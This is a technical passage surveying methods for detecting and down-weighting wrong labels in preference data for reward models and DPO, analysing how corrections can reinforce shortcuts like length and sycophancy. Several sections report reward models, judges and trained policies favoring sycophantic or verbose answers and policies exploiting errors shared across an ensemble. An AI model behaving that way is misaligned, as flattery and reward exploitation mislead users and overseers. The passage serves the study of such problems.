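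| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| *Provably Robust DPO* loss, given the true flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO are effectively tied, and extra flips hardly affect either one. Both also beat DPO when Luo and colleagues flipped no labels, so some of their advantage must come from something other than handling the added flips. They may be correcting errors already in UltraFeedback or limiting overfitting in the second pass.

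RW-DPO identified the flips much less accurately than in the simulations:

| Labels flipped | Pairs flagged | Flips found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.8% | 30.8% | 24% |
| 20% | 15.2% | 30.7% | 40% |
| 30% | 17.9% | 29.6% | 50% |

The precision is well above chance, which would be 10%, 20% and 30%. But it never exceeds 50%, so reversing all the flagged labels would not have reduced the number of errors, and muting them was the right choice. Flagged labels had an average reliability of roughly 0.75, which halves the push on a pair with a gap of zero and reduces it further when the gap is negative.

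PLC-DPO's corrections, by contrast, fell on flipped and clean pairs almost equally. The comparison with RW-DPO probably understates how well those corrections targeted the flips during training. Luo and colleagues recalculated PLC-DPO's flip shares from the final model, after it had trained on every flipped label twice. By then it could have memorized many of those labels, which would make them look clean. RW-DPO's reliabilities came from the second pass, when the policy had trained on each label only once. Timing may also explain why Cho and colleagues, who collected their flip shares during a single pass, report an AUROC of 0.731 for PLC-DPO.

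Both methods also ranked pairs less accurately than DPO, even though the judge preferred their answers. With 30% of labels flipped, the DPO model ranked 65.3% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 61.2% for RW-DPO and 61.0% for PLC-DPO. This is a concern for methods that use the policy's own gaps to assess labels, because a policy can write better answers while becoming less reliable for assessing its training data. The flips in this test were also random, and random errors are the least likely to mislead the policy about which features people prefer.

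## Whether the estimates reinforce the model's own biases

Label errors that follow a feature of the responses are more dangerous than random ones, because correcting them can create a feedback loop. A model first learns a shortcut, a feature such as length that often goes with better answers but does not make them better. It then gives small or negative gaps to pairs whose labels contradict the shortcut. If a developer takes those gaps as signs of weak preferences or wrong labels and flips, drops or down-weights the pairs, the next model trains on data with even less evidence against the shortcut.

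### A thousand pairs judged by length

Suppose the longer answer is better in 650 of 1,000 pairs, annotators mislabel 10% of the pairs at random, and a reward model scores answers by length alone.

| | Label is right | Label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is better | 585 (model agrees with label) | 65 (model disagrees) |
| Shorter answer is better | 315 (model disagrees) | 35 (model agrees) |

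The model's predictions differ from 380 labels. Flipping all of them corrects 65 wrong labels but also reverses 315 that were right, so label accuracy falls from 90% to 65%. Agreement between the labels and the model rises from 62% to 100%, which a developer could easily mistake for a sign of cleaner data.

Flipping every label that contradicts the model's ranking makes the labels match the model's rankings, so label accuracy afterwards equals the model's accuracy. For example, in a set of 1,000 pairs with 100 wrong labels, a model that ranks 95% of pairs correctly, with mistakes unrelated to the label errors, would contradict 95 of the wrong labels and 45 of the 900 right ones. Flipping those labels would raise label accuracy from 90% to 95%.

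The pattern of the model's mistakes also matters. A model that was right on 65% of pairs, but whose mistakes were unrelated to length, would spoil just as many labels as the length-based one. However, on the pairs where the shorter answer is better, 65% of its labels would still be right and a new model could learn from them, whereas the length-based flips leave none of those labels right.

Dropping the contradicted pairs does damage that is harder to detect. Of the 620 pairs that remain, 585 have correct labels, so label accuracy rises to 94%, and anyone who audited a sample of these labels would conclude that the filter had worked. But the developer has removed all 315 correct labels that favored a shorter answer, and every remaining label favors the longer one.

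### How the bias changes over several rounds

The milder operations work more gradually. For example, suppose a reward model can detect only length. Of the original labels, 620 favor the longer answer and 380 the shorter, so the model settles at a gap of log(620/380) = 0.49 in favor of the longer answer, a 62% preference. The developer uses the model's gaps to adjust how the original labels count, trains a new model, and repeats the process with the new model's gaps. The table gives the resulting preference for the longer answer.

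| Use of the gap | No correction | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label of σ(gap) | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Margin equal to the gap | 62% | 73% | 81% | 95% |
| Pair weight of σ(gap) | 62% | 73% | 81% | 95% |
| Flip or drop all negative gaps | 62% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The margin and the weight each add another 0.49 to the gap in every round, while the soft label only reproduces the gap. Real reward models also use other features, so these figures show the direction of the effect but are a poor guide to its size.

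Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a related loop, in which a model's outputs become part of later training data. They tracked measures such as gender bias in image classification, visual role labeling and language generation, and found that bias was more stable when the model's outputs behaved like samples from its training data. Soft labels have a similar property because they preserve the 62% to 38% split, while a label flip records the more likely answer every time. The comparison is loose because their loop added new outputs to a dataset rather than overwriting human labels.

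### Errors that an ensemble shares

Shared errors limit how much a developer gains by averaging several reward models. If the errors of ten models have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, their average is only as precise as that of 1.8 models with independent errors, and adding more models can never raise that number above 2.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much reward models have in common when they start from the same pretrained network. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each network five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit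 posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The models' scores differed more on responses that one of the models had picked as the best of several. Reward models from the same pretraining run as that model scored these responses higher than models from other runs did, so they shared some of its overestimates. This difference persisted in larger models. Given the same 16 responses, two models from different runs picked different ones more than half the time.

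Ensembles of five models from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than ensembles from a single run. At the largest size, the summaries they picked beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models from one run and 85.3% for a single model. The Fudan ensemble resembles the one-run ensembles because its models share a single base model.

Models from separate pretraining runs still shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy against an ensemble for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length under an ensemble that rewarded overall quality, and became shorter and less specific under one that rewarded factual accuracy. All the members of each ensemble rewarded these changes,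 so the spread of their scores did not reveal the shared errors. Such errors should be less extreme when an ensemble only scores a fixed set of pairs, because no policy is being trained toward responses that exploit them.

The spread also predicts ordinary errors poorly. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles on labels sampled from another reward model, so they knew the exact preference probability behind every label. The rank correlation between the ensemble's spread and its actual error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. They estimate that the spread explained at most 13% of the variation in error, and suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

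However, the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so a mean gap can be useful even where the spread is not. The test also treated the labeling model's preferences as the truth, so it could not detect any bias that model shared with the ensemble.

Some shared errors come from the base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on identical preference data with identical settings. They used both models to score one-word answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama model ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma model did, and words about relationships lower. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference narrowed early, then stabilized about a third of the way through training. In other runs, about 100,000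 pairs were enough to mitigate the difference, but a Qwen model still differed from both after training on that many.

Ten Llama reward models could therefore all classify a label as wrong because of something Llama learned before preference training. Adding models from other families would help expose such cases, but it would do little about a shortcut in the labels themselves, because models from every family can learn it.

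### Shortcuts in preference data and reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for five possible shortcuts: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They first examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many reward models. When only one response in a pair was structured as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

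The responses with more structure or jargon may also have been better in other ways, so these figures do not show that annotators chose them for those features. To isolate each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite a response to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four reward models trained on the Skywork data scored the same pairs.

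Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The features had a mean correlation of 0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. If these reward models scored their own training data, they would tend to give larger gaps to labels that favor the features, even though people slightly disliked those features in the controlled pairs.

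The problem varied a lot between features. The reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people liked structure about as much, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. They preferred sycophantic responses slightly less often than people did but disagreed with people on about 40% of those pairs, so similar overall rates do not mean that models and people made the same choices. The pairs were artificial, and the study does not show how often these features determine the sign of a gap in ordinary data.

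The model that wrote a response can also affect the response's reward score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward models favor text that one language model is unusually likely to write, compared with a panel of other models. It reports statistically significant correlations, which persisted under several ways of measuring them. If one model wrote most of the chosen responses in a dataset, part of each reward gap could reflect that model's style.

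More labels would not necessarily remove such patterns, because a persistent shift in one direction does not average out as labels accumulate. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this point about stressful working conditions, which may change what raters prefer, but it applies to any shared bias. The paper proposes an audit but has no experimental results.

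*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes the same problem for answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. It assumes a perfectly flexible reward model fitted to the exact share of people who prefer each response. Even then, agreement gets a higher learned reward if raters favor it strongly enough, so larger models and datasets won't necessarily remove a bias already in the preferences.

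### Label errors that follow length

Few correction methods have been tested on wrong labels that follow a feature people might use as a shortcut. Chittepu and colleagues simulate structured errors that fall mainly on nearly equal pairs, and Luo and colleagues tested feature-dependent flips in a simulation without a language model. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) provides a more direct test. Its method is Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO), and a different group developed PLC-DPO.

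GAPO weights each pair by how fragile its gap is. For each batch, it makes a temporary change to the policy, moving its parameters a short distance in the direction that most reduces the batch's average gap. The amount by which a pair's own gap falls is its anchor gap, Γ. The pair then trains with the weight

w = β σ(m − βΓ),

where m is a fixed margin. The more a pair's gap falls, the less the pair counts. A pair with a small or negative gap can therefore keep a high weight if its gap is stable.

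In their main test of robustness, Cho, Kim and Kim trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF after flipping some labels, either at random or by length to favor shorter responses. They compared GAPO with plain DPO and with Dr. DPO, a noise-robust variant that gives more weight to pairs that the policy already ranks as labeled. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each policy ranked correctly.

| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, flips by length | GAPO, flips by length |
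|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

Flipping 20% of the labels by length lowered Dr. DPO's score by 17.0 points and GAPO's by 8.5 points, while flipping 20% at random lowered each by about 2 points.

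Dr. DPO's results fit the feedback mechanism well. With 10% of labels flipped by length, Dr. DPO was 10.4 points better than DPO. At 20% it was 5.1 points worse, and at 40% it was 7.1 points worse and clearly below chance. We would expect this if the policy learned to prefer shorter responses once enough labels favored them, and Dr. DPO then reduced the influence of labels that conflicted with that preference. The study does not report which pairs Dr. DPO down-weighted, so this explanation is an inference.

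The study also reports no repeated runs for this test. DPO's accuracy was lower with 10% of labels flipped by length than with 20% or 30%, which suggests that differences of two or three points could be due to chance. Dr. DPO's drop of 12.9 points between 10% and 20% is less likely to be due to chance.

GAPO did best with up to 30% of labels flipped by length and tied with DPO at 40%. Its weights may be only part of the reason. Like SimPO, GAPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, whereas DPO and Dr. DPO add up the differences over the whole response. Averaging may make a preference for length harder to learn, whatever weights the pairs receive. Running SimPO on the same flipped labels would help separate the effect of averaging from that of the weights.

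Cho, Kim and Kim checked which pairs GAPO gave low weights, but only with randomly flipped labels. When they flipped 20% of labels, 30.1% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth had flipped labels, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth. Most of the lowest-weighted pairs therefore had unaltered labels. Nobody has shown whether GAPO gives low weights to pairs whose labels were flipped based on length.

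The artificial bias was also the opposite of the usual one. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the more verbose version of a response 60.1% of the time. Errors that favor longer responses could be harder to correct if the model already tends to prefer longer responses.

### When the judge shares the shortcut

A biased evaluation can make the damage look like an improvement. In the example with 1,000 pairs, a judge that always chose the longer answer would agree with a perfectly accurate model on 65% of pairs and with a model that also always chose the longer answer on 100%, so it would rank the worse model first.

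A judge with a weaker bias would still understate the difference. Suppose it judges by length on a random fraction s of the pairs and judges the rest correctly. The accurate model's measured lead is then 35 − 70s percentage points. At s = 0.2, a true lead of 35 points is measured as 21, and at s = 0.5 it disappears.

Eisenstein and colleagues observed a milder version of this problem. They evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with Google's PaLM 2, which had not trained on that data. With PaLM 2 as the evaluator, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse. They conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward model can overestimate the policy's performance.

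General-purpose language models have biases of their own. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges and found that they preferred the sycophantic version of a response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, measures length bias as how much more often a judge prefers the longer response than people do on the same comparisons. It uses people as the baseline because longer responses are often better, and preferring a response because it is better is not bias. The benchmark also compares judges with people when one of the responses comes from a model related to the judge. In most of these pairings, the judge favored the related model more than people and unrelated judges did.

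The same doubt applies to the Fudan, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO results, which rely mainly on GPT-4 or Skywork-Reward-V2 as the judge. The improvements may be real, but win rates could also have risen because a correction strengthened a shortcut that the judge favors too.

Held-out human labels only partly solve the problem, because test labels from the same annotators contain the same shortcuts. Researchers can avoid this by adding a bias to the training labels only. The test labels may still contain other errors, but a model will not score higher on them by learning the added bias.

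### Repeating the correction

The GAPO test shows that a method that works well on random errors can fail on systematic ones, but not that a reward model's corrections make the next model more biased. To test that, researchers would have to estimate preference strength, correct the labels, train a new model and repeat, measuring a known bias after every round. Cho, Ahn and Yun's checks on PLC-DPO address self-confirmation within a single training run, but not across successive models.

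Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, come close to the necessary experiment. They train reward models for responses to images and text, and correct existing preference data in three steps:

1. **Flip.** Several reward models estimate preference strength, and the method flips the half of the negative pairs with the lowest estimates.
2. **Check.** The group's own reward model scores each pair. If it agrees with the label, the pair stays in the dataset.
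3. **Relabel.** If it disagrees, several other models compare the two responses in both orders and vote on the label. The method discards ties.

The group then trains a new reward model on the corrected data, uses it to repeat the second and third steps on the whole training set, and trains again. They ran this procedure twice, adding different datasets each time. Overall accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 79.4% with the initial data to 80.0% after the first round and 80.5% after the second. Adding the same datasets without correction lowered accuracy to 75.5%.

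These results show that repeated correction can be useful, at least over two rounds. But each round also added new data, and the group did not track whether a preference for length or style grew. Overall accuracy could rise even as one of these biases grew stronger, because the corrections also removed other errors.

The order of the steps creates a risk that errors introduced in the first step are never corrected. In the 1,000-pair example, suppose the models in the first two steps all judge by length and the outside models in the third step are always right. The first step flips 190 of the 380 contradicted labels, making about 158 correct labels wrong and about 32 wrong labels correct. The flipped labels now agree with the reward model, so they never reach the third step. The final label accuracy is about 81%, down from 90%. If the method skipped the first step, all 380 pairs would reach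 the outside models and accuracy would rise to 96.5%.

Self-training uses a similar loop to label new pairs. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024), a reward model trained on human labels chooses the better response in unlabeled pairs, then trains on its most confident labels over several iterations. According to the paper, training on all of the model's labels would produce a final model that performs the same as the initial one. Selecting by confidence avoids this, but if confidence partly reflects length, length will predict the label unusually well in the selected pairs.

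*PerSPL* (2026), a self-training method for the preferences of individual users, takes several steps that could limit this effect. It replaces the model's labels in each round, so old mistakes do not accumulate in the dataset. It also recalibrates the model on human-labeled pairs only and restarts the reward model from random weights before the next round. The new model therefore does not start with the old one's parameters, but many of its training labels still come from the old model.

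No experiment seems to combine these elements yet. Researchers could plant length-dependent errors in the training labels, correct them over several rounds, and measure each new model's preference for length on pairs that differ mainly in length. They would also need a comparison run in which they altered the same number of labels at random in each round. If the preference for length grew only when the model chose which labels to alter, that would be direct evidence of the feedback loop.

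## Estimating strength with evidence from outside the model

To find a bias a model has already learned, a developer needs information the scoring model lacks. That could be new labels from people, judgments of how strong a preference is, edits that should not change which answer is better, a small dataset the developer trusts, or an assumption about which pairs annotators get wrong.

### Sending doubtful pairs to people

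People can correct a reward model directly, but their time is expensive. RLTHF, short for "reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback", uses a reward model's gaps to choose the pairs that people should label. As *RLTHF* describes it, each round builds on labels from a general-purpose language model:

1. **Label.** GPT-4o compares the two responses in every pair, following a written description of the task.
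2. **Rank.** A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same pairs. The method sorts the pairs by gap and finds the points where the sorted curve bends sharply at each end.
3. **Flip.** The method flips the labels with the most negative gaps without asking anyone. If the curve bends at a gap of 3 at the high end, the cutoff for flipping is −3.
4. **Ask.** People label pairs starting from that cutoff.
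5. **Retrain.** A new reward model trains on the human labels and on the pairs where GPT-4o's label had a large positive gap. Each human label appears four times, which is equivalent to a pair weight of 4.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat with the new reward model. To save effort, people worked on only a random quarter of each dataset. With labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, or about 9,700 pairs, the reward model's accuracy on test pairs reached 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. Each targeted label on this dataset improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair. On Reddit summaries, labels for 7% of the data raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%.

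The researchers also removed parts of the method, this time starting from the weaker GPT-4o mini. The table gives accuracy after five rounds.

| Version | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, but no repetition and no removal of doubtful pairs | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Five rounds of retraining without human labels barely changed accuracy. Adding human labels improved it little more when each counted once among many uncorrected labels. New evidence therefore needs enough weight to shift the patterns the model has already learned.

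A bias can still go undetected at the top of the ranking. People check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs there, to confirm that GPT-4o is broadly doing the task as intended. If GPT-4o favors long answers and the reward model learns this, labels that wrongly prefer long answers will have large positive gaps, and people will almost never see them. Nobody checks the automatic flips at the bottom.

### When a reward model supplies the "human" labels

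When RLTHF required a human label, the researchers looked it up in an existing dataset that they had already altered, so nobody labeled new pairs for these experiments. They had trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped every label with a negative gap, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the Reddit data. They used the resulting labels as ground truth in every experiment. *RLTHF* cites the Fudan group's work for this step, but that group flipped only the lowest 10% and 5%.

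The researchers had a sensible reason for altering the labels. RLTHF sends people the pairs that a model finds hardest, and the original annotators' mistakes are concentrated in those pairs. Annotators with far fewer pairs to judge might make fewer mistakes, so reusing the original labels could make the method seem worse than it is.

But flipping the label on every pair with a negative gap makes the labels match the reward model's ranking on every training pair. The simulated annotator is therefore that reward model, and the experiments show that RLTHF can recover most of its rankings from its labels on 6% or 7% of the pairs. Real people are less consistent, so their preferences would probably be harder to learn from so few labels. The experiments also saved no human effort, because the reward model used as the annotator had been trained on every human label in the dataset.

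The same caution applies to the accuracy figures. After RLTHF labeled all the training data in a final step, a new reward model reached 91.8% accuracy on HH-RLHF. If a quarter of the test labels were flipped too, and the model's remaining mistakes were unrelated to those flips, its predictions would match about 71% of the original labels, close to what the Fudan group's reward models achieved with ordinary training.

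The study's most striking claim is that RLTHF beats full human annotation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the answers of models trained with DPO against those of a model that had not had preference training:

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF win rate | Reddit summaries win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after the flips | 55.7% | 60.2% |
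| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |

The "Human" results in the main comparison are 55.7% and 60.2%, the same as for the flipped labels, so the claim compares two sets of labels that both depend on reward models. RLTHF's lead over the original labels is larger, but some of that lead comes from the ground truth used for its answers.

The researchers conclude from the second and third rows that flipping corrected more labels than it made wrong. That may be true, but labels that follow one reward model's ranking are also more consistent, which could help DPO even if many flips were wrong. Claude may also share some of the reward model's preferences.

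The altered labels make it impossible to test whether people would catch a bias. If the original reward model had learned to score long answers higher, the simulated annotator would favor them too and confirm the mistake. A proper test would collect new labels from several people on the pairs that RLTHF selects and evaluate the result on other newly labeled pairs.

### Asking which of two preferences is stronger

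People can also indicate how strong a preference is without putting a number on it. *Llama 2*'s annotators rated each preference on a four-level scale, which different people may use differently. Chittepu and colleagues propose showing an annotator two preference pairs, which can have different prompts, and asking which preference is stronger.

Their method, DPO-PoP ("preference over preferences"), uses the weaker pair's gap as the margin for the stronger pair:

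L = −log σ(d_s − m), with m = the weaker pair's gap, limited to between 0 and 10.

Here d_s is the policy's implicit reward gap on the stronger pair. A slowly updated copy of the policy computes the margin, so the margin does not jump from step to step. The method also treats the margin as a constant, because otherwise the policy could lower its loss by ranking the weaker pair backwards.

If the stronger pair has a gap of 3 and the weaker pair a gap of 1, the push on the stronger pair is 0.12, compared with 0.05 under plain DPO. If both gaps are 3, the push is 0.5. If the weaker pair's gap is negative, the margin is zero and the method reduces to plain DPO.

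The choice of comparisons also affects how much each pair counts, because training uses only the stronger pair in each comparison. Chittepu and colleagues normally made twice as many comparisons as there were pairs. With random comparisons, training then uses the strongest pair about four times, a pair of middling strength about twice and the weakest pair never, so random sampling also acts as a pair weight. They also tried "iterative" sampling, which compares every pair with two weaker ones so that all pairs count about equally.

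The tests of DPO-PoP used Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback. In the first test, the difference between the dataset's scores for the two responses determined which preference was stronger. In the second, GPT-4.1 judged comparisons among 5,000 pairs. The win rates are against plain DPO, with the reward model UltraRM as judge.

| Training | Win rate, dataset scores | RewardBench, dataset scores | Win rate, GPT-4.1 | RewardBench, GPT-4.1 |
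|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | – | 75.5 | – | 73.1 |
| Score difference as margin | 61.3% | 77.5 | 56.9% | 73.8 |
| Score difference as pair weight | 53.7% | 77.1 | 50.7% | 73.5 |
| DPO-PoP, random | 62.4% | 78.9 | 62.2% | 73.6 |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 57.8% | 76.7 | – | – |

With dataset scores, random DPO-PoP's win rate was only about one point higher than the score margin's, which is within the uncertainty across training runs. The result is still useful, because DPO-PoP needed only the order of the strengths, while the score margin needed the scores themselves. With GPT-4.1's judgments, the lead was over five points, although GPT-4.1 agreed with the order of the dataset scores only 75.4% of the time. The RewardBench scores show that the model did not also get better at ranking existing pairs.

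Pair weights alone probably don't explain the improvement, since using the score difference as a weight did much worse. The strength judgments also matter, because win rates fell when Chittepu and colleagues replaced them with random ones. Iterative sampling raised accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs from 71.2% to 80.0%, but accuracy rose slightly more when the judgments were random. That gain therefore comes from how the method selects comparisons, not from information about strength.

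DPO-PoP adds a modest amount of computation to each step, but the full training took 20.7 hours, compared with 8.4 for one pass of DPO and 16.7 for two. The best baseline with two passes had a win rate of 59.5%, so longer training does not explain DPO-PoP's lead. Human judgments would add even more work, because an annotator would have to read two prompts and four responses for each comparison.

No human judged preference strength in these experiments. Language models produced the UltraFeedback scores, GPT-4.1 made the other comparisons, and UltraRM was trained on UltraFeedback. A separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, ranked the methods similarly in the first test, with win rates of 64.3% for random DPO-PoP and 62.8% for the score margin. But all of these models may share a bias. If an annotator thinks a long answer is much better than a short one because of its length, DPO-PoP gives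 that pair a margin more often. The policy still determines the size of the margin, so any bias in the policy's gaps also affects that size.

### Editing away a suspected shortcut

A developer who suspects that a reward model relies on a shortcut can remove the shortcut from a response and check whether the model's preference changes. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this while training a reward model. Before training, it uses simple rules to create edited copies of each chosen response. The rules may remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition, tone down confident or flattering phrases, or shorten a response that is much longer than the rejected one.

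During training, the current model computes the gap d for the original pair and the gap d′ for each edited copy, with the rejected response unchanged. The sensitivity score and pair weight are

s = average of |d − d′| + μ × (share of edits with d′ < 0)

w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

Here μ sets the penalty for an edit that leaves the model favoring the rejected response. If an edit reduces a gap from 2 to 1.6, the weight is 0.6, and if it reduces the gap to −0.5, the weight is 0.1. The edited copies are used only to set the weight. Training on them as well lowered accuracy.

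These weights can work against the feedback loop. In the earlier example of a reward model that can detect only length, using the gap as a margin or a weight raised the preference for the longer answer from 62% to 73% in one round. Suppose instead that an edit makes the longer chosen response as short as the rejected one. The gap g then drops to zero, so each of the 620 pairs whose label favors the longer answer gets a weight of 1 − g. If the other 380 keep their full weight, training settles where

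e^g = (620/380)(1 − g),

which gives a gap of about 0.23 and a 56% preference for the longer answer.

The penalty term can partly undo this benefit because it lowers the weight of a pair whose gap is already negative, even if the edit changes nothing. A pair correctly labeled in favor of the shorter answer can therefore still lose weight if the model scores the longer answer higher.

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 reward models on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface features don't reliably indicate quality, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model started well below chance, which suggests that surface features had misled it. Its accuracy on the easy part barely changed, from 91.3% to 91.1%. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to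 RewardBench, the smaller model gained 2.6 points and the larger one only 0.1.

The weights have to be updated as the model learns, because an untrained reward model has not yet learned the shortcuts that the edits are supposed to expose. When Liu and colleagues computed the weights once before training, the smaller model's overall RM-Bench score was 66.4%, below the 69.0% for plain training. Recomputing them throughout training raised the score to 73.1%.

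They estimate the overhead at 12% to 13%, based on how many operations the hardware performed per hour. Scoring the edited responses also adds operations, so training time may increase by more than that.

The method can only find shortcuts for which someone has written a rule. It would mostly fail to detect a preference for technical jargon, which many reward models showed in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues. The rules also leave the rejected response unedited, so the method would miss a shortcut there.

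Some edits may remove useful content, because outside math and code an edit passes the check if at least 55% of its tokens overlap with the original. Even an edit that keeps the useful content can be misleading. In the Bharadwaj study, people liked structured answers about as much as reward models did. If removing a list changes the gap a lot, the change could therefore reflect a real preference for lists, and lowering the pair's weight would weaken that preference.

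### Weighting pairs by results on trusted data

A developer with a small set of trusted labels can use them to weight pairs without guessing which features are shortcuts. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) choose pair weights that make the trained reward model do well on the trusted set. A pair with a negative gap can still get a high weight if training on it improves performance on that set.

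All weights start at one. The reward model trains on the weighted Bradley-Terry loss for a short stretch, typically 5% to 10% of a full run. The method then calculates how a small change in each pair's weight during that stretch would have changed the loss on the target set. This derivative is called a metagradient. The method raises the weights whose increase would have lowered the target loss, lowers those whose increase would have raised it, and continues training. After a full run, it restarts the reward model but keeps the weights.

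The main experiments used 155,577 human preferences for training, all from Arena, a site where users compare answers from anonymous models. One target set contained 6,796 pairs on science, math and coding. Some of their labels came from paid annotators with relevant degrees or work experience, and others from checks of mathematical correctness. The learned weights reduced the loss on a separate test set of the same kind from 0.663 to 0.557. Random guessing gives 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned very little useful for these questions.

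The trusted pairs could also go into the training data. Driss and colleagues compared the two uses with about 33,000 Arena pairs as the base. For every number of trusted pairs they tried, they got the best result by reserving 250 as the target and training on the rest. A few hundred careful labels may therefore be enough to guide the weights.

The weights also helped with two kinds of doubtful data. When the researchers mixed in 10,000 pairs that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or malicious users, the weights of those pairs fell during training, and performance recovered in almost all cases. The researchers also combined 45,000 human labels with 110,000 from Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with Arena users 68% of the time. The combined data gave the best result when the weights were learned, but did no better than the human labels alone when they weren't.

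Learning the weights takes a lot of compute because it requires several training runs. Reaching a competitive result took 58 GPU-hours with about 77,000 pairs and a model of only 0.5 billion parameters. A developer can learn the weights on a small model and reuse them on a larger one, which improved models of up to 7 billion parameters. A version that predicts weights from the text of a pair also worked on new data.

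The weights can overfit the target set. When the target was 3,000 expert-level questions from Arena, the first few updates lowered the test loss, but further updates raised it while the target loss kept falling. Developers therefore need a third set of trusted labels to decide when to stop.

Selecting pairs with a trusted target set can still introduce a length bias. Driss and colleagues also tested TracIn, an older method that uses gradients to estimate which pairs will help most on the target and keeps those. In the 10% of the Arena data it kept, the chosen response was shorter than the rejected one in 80.6% of pairs, compared with 40.3% in the full data. The reward model trained on these pairs had a test loss of 1.74, far worse than guessing. The researchers checked several such selection methods for length but did not report the same check for their own weights.

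Any bias in the target labels will also shape the weights. The expert-level questions came from the same site as the training data, so they cannot expose a bias that Arena users share. Labels based on mathematical correctness are less likely to carry such a bias, but they cover few situations where style or flattery might influence people.

### Predicting mistakes from the features of a pair

Another option is to assume that annotators make more mistakes on certain kinds of pairs, such as those with long or confusing responses. *When Human Preferences Flip* builds this assumption into FA-DPO, or flipping-aware DPO. Each pair has a probability ε that its label was flipped, and the loss is

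L = −log[(1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d)].

This is the RW-DPO formula with a reliability of 1 − ε. FA-DPO predicts ε for every pair with one logistic regression instead of estimating each reliability separately. The regression's six features are the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. When the policy's gap is zero, the push toward the label is 0.5 for ε = 0, 0.3 for ε = 0.2, and −0.3 for ε = 0.8.

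Training alternates between updating the policy and fitting the regression, so it needs no new labels and takes about as much compute as DPO. The only information from outside the model is the developer's choice of features.

The researchers tested FA-DPO by flipping labels according to a simulated rule based on such features. They gave FA-DPO only the length features, so that its model of the mistakes would not match the rule exactly. The table shows results for Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback. Accuracy is measured on test pairs with unflipped labels, and the win rate is against the model before preference training.

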